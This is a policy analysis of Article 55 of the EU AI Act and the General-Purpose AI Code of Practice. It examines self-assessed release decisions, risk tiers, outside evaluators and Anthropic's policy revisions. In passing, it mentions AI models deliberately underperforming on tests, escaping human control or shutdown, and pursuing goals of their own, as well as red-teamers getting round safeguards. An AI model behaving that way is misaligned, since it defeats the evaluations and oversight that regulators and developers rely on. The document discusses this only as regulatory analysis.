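# Testing duties without an approval step: is Article 55 of the EU AI Act safety regulation?

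## What Article 55 requires and what it leaves out

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a program that sorts job candidates. A separate chapter, which includes Article 55, concerns general-purpose AI models. These are the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own software. Article 55 applies to the developers of the most capable models. These developers must test their models and reduce the risks they pose to the public. They do not need a regulator's permission to release a model, and the article sets no score that a model must reach first. People disagree about whether such duties amount to safety regulation.

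Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the Act with the latest changes marked. Under that text, a provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, for money or free of charge. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

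### Which models fall under it

Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the companies and products that build on the model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as these models improve.

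In practice, classification often depends on how much computation was used to train the model. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it can change the threshold. Publishing a model's weights (the values that training produces) so that anyone can download and run it does not remove it from the systemic-risk class, because the chapter's exemptions for open-source models do not cover that class.

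Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. They argue that large-scale manipulation or discrimination can cause widespread disruption whichever model produces it, and that a count of training operations may miss a smaller system deep inside critical infrastructure. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) gives an example. ESM3 is a biology model, and the worry is that its release could make biological weapons easier to develop. Restricting access would be a typical safeguard under Article 55. But the paper finds that ESM3 does not seem to qualify as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, partly because the Act's wording is ambiguous and partly because the Commission's non-binding guidelines interpret it narrowly. Stricter release rules for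 that class would therefore probably not cover ESM3.

### The four duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on documentation and copyright. Article 55(1) adds four more for models with systemic risk.

Providers must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model or get round its safeguards, and the provider must document that testing. The article does not specify who runs the tests.

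Providers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including the sources of those risks. This is the broadest duty in Article 55 because it covers risks from the model's development, its placing on the market and its use. A provider therefore has to consider how customers and criminals will use the model, as well as how it behaves in the laboratory. The coverage of development is in some tension with Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act any research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Article 55 applies less clearly to a model that a company uses only internally than to a released one.

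They must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
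- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Finally, providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Theft is the obvious concern, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards.

### Three ways to show compliance

Someone has to turn words like "adequate" and "mitigate" into instructions that engineers can follow. Article 55(2) gives providers three routes.

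Providers may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised technical standard from the European standards bodies is available. Once the standard exists, they may comply with it and gain a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities initially assume that they have fulfilled any duties to the extent the standard covers them. Providers may instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

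The relevant code is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025. The European Commission says thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55, and the other two chapters cover the transparency and copyright duties of all providers of general-purpose AI models. The Code is voluntary, and the Commission says it adds no obligations to those already in the Act.

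The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole document, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Article 55 concerns only a handful of developers, so many of the smaller signatories have little to do with it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 31 July 2025), so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

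Meta is not a signatory to the Code. It announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reported. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reproduces a statement by Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, that the Code brought "legal uncertainties for model developers" and measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". His statement contradicts the Commission's view that the Code creates nothing new. The disagreement has limited effect under Article 55, because a company that does not sign the Code keeps every duty in the article and loses only the easier way of proving that it has met them.

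Signing the Code does not conclusively prove compliance either. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Recital 41 describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and adds that they do not grant a presumption of conformity. A signatory that follows the Code has good evidence of compliance, and the Commission has undertaken to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow it. But the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken Article 55.

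The same amendment left a loose end. It deleted the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU, yet Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice". Recital 41 fills the gap by explaining that providers can rely on a code that has passed an assessment of its adequacy, as this one has. (The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, apparently by mistake for 55(2), since 54(2) deals with something else.)

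### When the duties apply

A provider that places a model on the market on or after 2 August 2025 has to comply with Article 55 from the start. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat the Code's signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including fines, took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first requests for information, which are formal demands for documents and answers, before the end of that month.

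The July 2026 amendment changed neither these dates nor the wording of Article 55. The delay reported in headlines applies to the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, which now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. The stated reason for the delay was that standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* also describes the amendment as mainly a postponement for high-risk systems and dates the general-purpose duties to August 2025.

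### What the text does not contain

Article 55 has no procedure for applying for approval. Article 53 requires a provider to keep technical documentation, including its evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Article 52 a provider must notify the Commission without being asked, but the notification concerns only the model's classification. Article 52 lets the Commission classify a model as having systemic risk, but not rule that it is too dangerous to sell. Signatories of the Code also send the AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards, but that requirement comes from the Code.

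Article 55 does not require providers to get authorisation before releasing a model. The closest requirement in the chapter is in Article 54, under which providers from outside the EU, including all the large American developers, must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. The representative must verify that the provider has fulfilled its duties under Article 55. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. As written, this is a real check, although the provider chooses the representative, which has no power to forbid a release.

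Article 55 sets no threshold of acceptable risk. The figure of 10^25 operations determines which models enter the class, not which of them may go on sale. The article requires providers to mitigate risks but does not specify how much risk may remain. It also sets no waiting period, so under Article 55 a provider could release a model on the same day it completes its assessment.

Other parts of the Act do include approval steps. Under Article 5(3), police who want to use live facial recognition in a public place need "prior authorisation" from a court or an independent authority, which may grant it only if it is satisfied from objective evidence that the use is necessary and proportionate. (In an emergency, police may start first and apply within 24 hours.) The July 2026 amendment added Article 75(1e), which makes the AI Office responsible for testing certain high-risk systems before they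 reach the market, to verify that they comply and "may be placed on the market". Outside bodies do the testing on the Commission's behalf. This applies only to the small group of systems that already need an assessment by an outside body. The AI Office has no such task for the models those systems are built on.

A provider that releases a model without first evaluating it, or without mitigating the risks it found, breaches Article 55 on any natural reading, and the Commission can demand documents and impose fines. The law therefore affects the release decision but leaves it to the provider, who knows that the Commission may review it afterwards.

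### The parts of a deployment gate

A deployment gate is a legal rule that bars a model's release until someone other than its developer has approved it. Several kinds of regulation can contain one. Under approval regulation, the usual regime for medicines, a company may sell a product only after a regulator has judged its evidence sufficient. Under licensing, a company needs permission for an activity, such as training or releasing a frontier model. Conformity assessment is the EU's product-law procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Either the maker or an outside body carries it out, depending on the case, and it acts as a deployment gate only when an outside body does. The AI Act uses conformity assessment for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models.

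A full gate has four parts, and a law can contain some of them without the others.

- Release is forbidden by default. Article 55 works the other way round: a provider may release its model unless something stops it.
- The developer bears the burden of proof. Here Article 55 goes part of the way, because a provider outside the Code and the standards has to demonstrate that its own methods are adequate. Nothing in the article keeps the model off the market in the meantime.
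- Someone else sets the criterion. The legislators set the duties, but under the Code the provider writes the acceptance criteria, the tests by which it judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Article 56(9) allows the Commission to issue common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. It has found this one adequate.
- Someone else decides. Under Article 55 the provider decides.

Carey (2025) gives the sharpest version of the resulting criticism in *Regulating Uncertainty*. He writes that the concept of systemic risk "merely gives the appearance of regulatory action" while leaving open which risks exist and how far they extend, and handing key decisions about them to private companies. Hacker and colleagues find the same complaint elsewhere in the literature under the name "risk theatre". Carey does want these models regulated. He published a year before the Commission could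 fine anyone under these rules, so his argument is about the law's design and cannot settle how the law works when officials enforce it.

Critics say Article 55 amounts to documented self-assessment, because the company that wants to release a model also judges whether it is safe enough. Defenders answer that Article 55 is safety regulation even without prior approval, because companies have a binding duty to test and reduce risk, they face fines if they don't, and a regulator can step in later.

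## How a provider decides to release a model under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turns Article 55's general duties into a procedure for deciding whether to release a model. A provider that has signed the Code may not release a model until it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. This default ban on release is the first part of a deployment gate, but the provider itself decides when to lift it, using acceptance criteria that it wrote.

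*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out this procedure in ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. The two most important documents are the Safety and Security Framework ("Framework") and the Model Report. The Framework describes how the provider assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risks across all its models. The Model Report covers one model and explains why the provider thinks it can go ahead. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published an example Framework based mainly on the Code, with placeholder sections for companies to fill in.

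### From a list of risks to a decision

The provider must complete a full assessment at least once before placing the model on the market. It starts by identifying the risks. Every provider has to consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making it much easier for someone to build a weapon;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
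- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or at people who take high-stakes decisions.

The provider must also look for other risks of the kinds named in the Act's definition and decide which of them are systemic. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

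The provider then analyses each risk. It gathers background information, for instance from incident databases or expert interviews, and tests the model. It works out how a scenario could lead to harm and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. The tests must be at least state of the art. Testers must be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the criminals in the scenario, and they must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The Code also requires independent external evaluation, with some exceptions. The rules for the final estimate are much looser, and a provider may give either a probability range and a sum in euros or just a word such as "moderate".

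Under Measure 4.1, the provider next compares what it has found with its acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must include measurable risk tiers, which are levels of danger defined mainly by what the model can do. The Framework must also describe, in general terms, which safeguards the provider would need once a model reaches each tier. Reaching a tier doesn't rule out a release, but the provider needs the safeguards it has assigned to that tier. For other risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In every case, it must explain in writing why its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

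The Framework must include at least one tier above the model's current level. If a model reaches the highest tier, the provider must add a higher one. The provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

The comparison must include a safety margin, which in practice means treating the model as somewhat more dangerous than the tests suggest. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that users find ways round the safeguards. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and gives no figure for it.

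Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so a finding that the risks are unacceptable could in principle stop a training run or keep a company from using the model internally.

If the risk is unacceptable, or if the provider can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, the provider must bring it down before proceeding. It has to do three things:

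- keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary;
- add safety or security measures;
- identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

The safety measures could include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, blocking harmful outputs, or giving access only to vetted users at first. The Code doesn't limit the number of rounds. Before release, the provider doesn't have to tell the AI Office when a round has ended badly, but it must keep track of its key decisions and provide that information on request.

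The Code lets the company choose who makes the final decision. It describes one division of responsibility that it treats as sufficient. Under it, executives who run research or products also manage the risks, while another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do it. The monitoring executive must not be responsible for research or products. A board committee oversees both.

### An invented example

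Suppose that a provider called Tarn has built a model that is good at programming. Its Framework contains three tiers for cyber offence:

- Tier 1: the model helps a trained person to exploit software flaws that are already public.
- Tier 2: the model, given only a goal, breaks into a simulated network of a mid-sized company in at least 20% of attempts.
- Tier 3: the model does the same to a simulated network of an electricity operator in at least 20% of attempts.

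Tarn sets the threshold for Tier 2 at a 20% success rate but treats it as reached at 15%, to leave a safety margin. Tarn chose the threshold, the margin and the type of network. Another provider could choose differently and still follow the Code, provided it could justify its choices.

In the first test, the model breaks into the company network in 13 of 100 attempts, which keeps it below Tier 2. A team member points out that real attackers would give the model better tools and more time. When the testers do the same, it succeeds in 18 of 100 attempts. This is below the 20% threshold for Tier 2 but within Tarn's five-point margin, so Tarn treats the model as having reached Tier 2. The result depends on the tools and time the testers give the model and on the size of the margin. With a one-point margin, 18% would have left the model in Tier 1.

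Tarn's Framework allows the release of a Tier 2 model if testers get round its safeguards in no more than two of 100 attempts. In the first round they succeed nine times, so the risk is unacceptable and Measure 4.2 requires Tarn to hold the model back. Tarn improves the filter that blocks requests for help with attacks and restricts the most dangerous functions to vetted security companies. In the next round the testers succeed once, and Tarn determines that the cyber risk is acceptable. It has reached the same conclusion about the other risks and the overall risk, so it releases the model.

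In the last step, Tarn chose to compare the raw result, one success in 100 attempts, with its limit. That is a small sample, and a standard 95% confidence interval around the result extends to about 5%, well above the limit. A more cautious provider would have used the top of the interval and run many more tests before releasing the model.

The Code restricts these choices. Tarn has to use state-of-the-art methods and justify its criteria in writing. Its Model Report must contain all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If Tarn had set the Tier 2 threshold at 95%, it would have had to explain to the AI Office why a model that breaks into nine out of ten networks belongs in Tier 1.

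### Lighter duties for models that resemble earlier ones

Many releases are small updates or cheaper versions of existing models. For these, the Code has a category of "similarly safe or safer" models. A provider compares the new model with an older one, the safe reference model, separately for each risk. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the harm could occur.
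- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference, for example in design or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly Model Report updates that the Code otherwise requires for a provider's most capable models. The provider still has to file a Model Report and explain in it why the model qualifies.

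The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment. Models on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 are an exception. They can serve as references without that assessment if the provider knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. A series of comparisons can therefore begin with a model that nobody has assessed under the Code.

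The category is of little use for a model clearly more capable than its predecessors, since such a model would score too high on the benchmarks. However, nothing in the text prevents a provider from using each new model as the reference for the next, so small gains in capability could add up. The provider would have to notice this itself or rely on the AI Office to notice it in the Model Reports.

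### What the AI Office receives, and when

The AI Office first learns about a model through the notification under Article 52(1), which has a two-week deadline. A new signatory must then confirm its Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Confirming a Framework means obtaining the approvals that the company's own rules require, so no outside body takes part. The provider must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation.

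The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. Measure 7.7 allows the provider to send it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay.

Suppose Tarn has just signed the Code and wants to release its model on 1 March 2027. This example uses a tight schedule so that the deadlines fall close together.

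| Date | What Tarn does | What the AI Office has |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 4 January | Learns that the training run will pass 10^25 operations | Nothing |
| Monday 18 January | Last day to notify the Commission | Notice that the model meets the condition for systemic risk |
| Monday 15 February | Last day to confirm the Framework | No new document |
| Monday 22 February | Last day to give access to the Framework | The Framework, including the acceptance criteria |
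| Monday 1 March | Releases the model | The Model Report, or an interim report |
| Monday 22 March | Last day to send the full Model Report, if delayed | The full Model Report |

Tarn never has to wait for an answer. It can continue working while the Commission considers the notification. The AI Office may read the Framework and object to the 20% threshold, but the Code doesn't require it to respond, and Tarn can release the model without a response. Tarn can submit the Model Report, which contains the test results and its reasons for going ahead, on the same day it releases the model.

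If Tarn uses the extra 15 business days, the AI Office receives the evidence even later. The interim report must justify the decision to proceed and describe any changes that affect the wider risk landscape. The detailed test results, the samples and the external evaluators' reports can follow three weeks after the public has started using the model. The AI Office has some discretion, because it can refuse to accept that the provider is acting in good faith. The provider would then have to submit the complete report on the day of release, but it could still release the model.

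The Code does impose some delay. A new signatory can't release a model in the two weeks after confirming its Framework. Samwald and colleagues describe at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. A provider that tested a powerful new model over a weekend would therefore have trouble showing that it had followed the Code. The AI Office may hear about a model much earlier than in this example, because a company planning a very large training run will often know in advance that it will pass the threshold. Officials could use that time to ask questions informally.

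A company that already has a Framework follows a shorter timeline. It notifies the Commission of its next model and sends a Model Report when it releases the model. It must later update the report if something materially undermines its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, such as a serious incident or a new way of making the model more capable. If the company's own changes to the model require an update, it must finish a new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. It then has five business days after confirming the updated report to give the AI Office access, so here too the AI Office may receive the report after the release.

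### The provider writes the test

Critics who object to self-assessment object mainly to this procedure. Tarn set the threshold, the margin and the limit on successful attacks, ran the tests, and declared that the model had passed. It has reasons to choose a lenient test, because its competitors may be about to release similar models and every week of further testing costs it money.

The Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best at a given time. If all providers have lenient criteria, a lenient provider is following best practice. Many measures instead require the state of the art, which goes beyond best practice and includes outside research, but the state of the art in testing doesn't determine how much risk the public should bear.

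CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but replies that they have to choose it in advance (CSET, 2025). Because the criteria already exist when the results come in, providers "cannot adjust their level of tolerance flexibly ahead of deployment decisions". A company with a written threshold has to respond when a model crosses it, which would be an improvement on earlier practice. CSET cites reviews of frontier companies' risk management which found that almost none had defined an acceptable level of risk, so they could decide how much to tolerate when a model was ready for release.

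CSET's reply is about when a provider sets its criteria, so it doesn't help if the criteria were lenient from the start. It also depends on the criteria staying the same until the provider decides, which the Code doesn't guarantee. Under Measure 1.3, signatories must update their Framework "as appropriate". They must review it at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the Framework changed, but not the AI Office's consent.

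Tarn could have used this by raising its limit from two successful attacks to ten after the testers got round the safeguards nine times. If it had confirmed the new version on Friday 26 February and released the model on Monday 1 March, it would have had until Friday 5 March to give the AI Office access to the change. The Code doesn't settle whether the two-week rule prevents this. An updated Framework is arguably still "the Framework" and so needs confirming two weeks before the release, but the measure on access mentions the Framework and its updates separately, while the two-week rule mentions only the Framework.

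Such a change would be risky for Tarn. The changelog would show that it had relaxed the limit three days before the release, and the Model Report would show the nine successful attacks. Tarn would have to justify the new limit on safety grounds, and an official who compared the two documents would probably conclude that Tarn had changed the limit to fit the result. CSET is right that criteria written in advance make last-minute changes harder, but wrong that providers can't make them. The Code makes such changes visible and leaves the AI Office to deal with them afterwards.

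Banning all updates to the criteria would also cause problems. Tests become outdated as models improve, and a provider that discovers a new danger should be able to tighten its criteria at once. The Code requires providers to define new tiers when a model reaches the highest existing one, so they will often be rewriting their criteria just as their most capable models approach release.

### Anthropic's revised policy

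Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been writing and revising such criteria for longer than any of its competitors. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes it as the first policy of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and these have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

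Anthropic's original policy resembled the tiers in the Code. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version added a broader clause that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. That clause was in a footnote, and many people read the pledge as unconditional.

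Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards but moved some stronger planned ones, such as protection against theft by the best-resourced states, to the recommendations.

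The new policy still provides for delay in two situations, both involving very powerful models. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead over competitors, for as long as it believes the lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, while its own protection is weaker. Otherwise the policy relies mainly on public safety goals and on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to release. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

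The timing of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy bears on CSET's argument. One of the old thresholds concerned models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated in its policy's change log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

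Anthropic removed a threshold that it had set in advance, at a time when it was finding it hard to show that its models were still below it. This sequence doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid the threshold. The company had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable new models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the statement.

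Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's reasons, which points to a weakness in fixed criteria. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. A provider that can't move the threshold can still interpret test results generously. In Tarn's case, the provider could have stopped testing after the first test, at 13%.

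The comparison is limited because the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and may not be the Framework that Anthropic uses under the Code. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's AI safety law and "other regulatory requirements". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that this document covers cyberattacks. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy removed its references to cyber operations, but the Code requires tiers for cyber offence, so the policy couldn't serve as a complete Framework on its own. The February revision is evidence of what a company may do with its own criteria when the main risk is to its reputation, but it doesn't show that Anthropic weakened any commitment it made under the Code.

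A signatory also couldn't simply copy the change. Measure 4.2 allows it to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, with no exception for companies whose competitors are less careful. To get the same result, a signatory would have to include competitors' behaviour in its acceptance criteria and explain why those criteria still ensure an acceptable level of risk. The Code doesn't expressly forbid this, but the explanation would be difficult. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to go ahead in some cases partly because other companies' models already pose a high risk.

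Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later viewed it more favourably because they preferred honesty about the company's constraints to a promise it probably wouldn't have kept. They still objected that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

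Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, which had reached version 3.3 by 26 May 2026. Some changes added oversight. For example, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the remaining threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing in which the company based this finding on "what we expect from future models" rather than on observations of current ones. The documentation for its newest released model, dated one day earlier, stated that this model had not met the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. Anthropic used its discretion cautiously here. Under version 3.0, meeting the threshold led to more work on security and monitoring,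 and to an outside review of the Risk Report if the company redacted it heavily. It required a pause only if one of the two situations involving competitors applied. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and in the same month it postponed the training of its next model from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

Under the Code, an official with legal powers at least receives every new version of a signatory's Framework and the reasons for the changes. But the Code does not require providers to judge each model by the criteria in force when they began testing it. Such a requirement would prevent the last-minute adjustment that CSET thought impossible, and could still allow providers to tighten their criteria at any time.

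## Who checks the provider's tests

Critics who call the Code documented self-assessment object that the provider writes its own acceptance criteria, runs its own tests and reports on them to the AI Office. An official who reads the report on release day can see whether it is complete, but will find it much harder to see whether the testers tried hard enough. A company in a hurry can write a thorough report about a weak test. On this view, the duty to document produces a lot of paperwork and leaves the developer as free to release a model as it was before the law.

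Several critics have made parts of this argument about the Code. In March 2025, civil society organisations told the Commission that the third draft contained "a retreat from default third-party evaluation", according to *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a commentary by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that joined the protest. In the same month, negotiators of the AI Act complained to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, that the draft had made the assessment of some risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary" (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). Their letter is about which risks a provider must assess, but this also affects the checking, because outside evaluators test for the risks that the provider has identified. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for requiring risk tiers and indicators while giving "insufficient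 operational guidance" on using them. An official who thinks a test was weak therefore has little to compare it with.

Other criticism often quoted in this debate is about other parts of the Act or the AI industry in general. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers for the view that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. That criticism concerns the Act's risk categories and high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, not Article 55. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, object that across the AI industry, verifying a model's safety falls mostly to its developer or to outside evaluators hired to test the finished product. Their objection is harder to answer than the others because they count hired evaluators as part of the problem.

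### Outside evaluators under the Code

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, requires outside testing, though Article 55 itself does not. For each systemic risk, a signatory must have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model. The outside tests are part of the full assessment, so the evaluators must do them before the model goes on the market.

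The provider chooses the evaluators and must explain its choice in the Model Report. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect confidential information if they need access to it. Appendix 3.5 has no rule on who pays the evaluators, but the provider must give them adequate computing power and engineering support.

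The provider must also give the evaluators adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal calculations, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need that version because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look less capable than it is. The provider must share relevant information, such as training data and earlier test results. It may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass their tests.

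The evaluators' findings don't bind the provider. Suppose Tarn, the invented company from the previous section, hires a firm that gets round the model's safeguards in four of 100 attempts. Tarn's own testers succeeded once, and Tarn's limit is two. The firm can't stop the release, but Tarn has to take the result into account, attach any available report by the firm to its Model Report, and explain whether and how the firm's input affected its decision. If Tarn released the model anyway, it would give the AI Office evidence that the model had exceeded Tarn's own limit.

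After release, providers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days.

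Under Appendix 3.5, if a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a risk, the provider doesn't have to use outside evaluators for that risk or give them free access after release. Since each new model can serve as the reference for the next, small improvements could add up over several releases without an outside test.

A provider is also exempt from outside testing if it looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it has identified. In Tarn's case, the call could run from Monday 4 January to Friday 29 January. The chosen firm could test the model for the next 20 business days, and Tarn could still release it on Monday 1 March. If nobody qualified had applied, Tarn could release the model on the same day without an outside test. It would have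 to allow for the added uncertainty, perhaps by widening its safety margin from five points to eight, and show in the Model Report that it had met the conditions for the exemption.

The Code doesn't settle what happens if evaluators are available but reject the provider's terms. A provider that offered little time or demanded a veto over publication might fail to appoint anyone. It would have trouble claiming the exemption, since under the Code, evaluators must have adequate time and should control the publication of their findings. But it would make that claim in the Model Report, which the AI Office may not see until the model is on sale.

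### Three other arrangements in EU law

The AI Act contains two procedures for checking high-risk systems, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, contains another. The Code could have included similar procedures.

The lightest conformity assessment procedure is internal control, set out in Annex VI of the AI Act, which involves no outside body. The maker of a system checks that its quality management meets the legal requirements. It then examines its own technical documentation and confirms that it designed the system, and will monitor it, as the documentation describes. It signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that makers of high-risk systems must use this procedure in areas including education, employment and law enforcement.

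Annex VII adds a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority to assess products. The maker submits its quality management system and technical documentation to the body, which examines both and can ask for more evidence. If the maker's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run its own. It then issues a certificate or refuses one and gives its reasons. Without the certificate, the maker can't sell the system. The body also carries out regular audits afterwards. Makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, must use this procedure unless they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications, in which case they can choose internal control.

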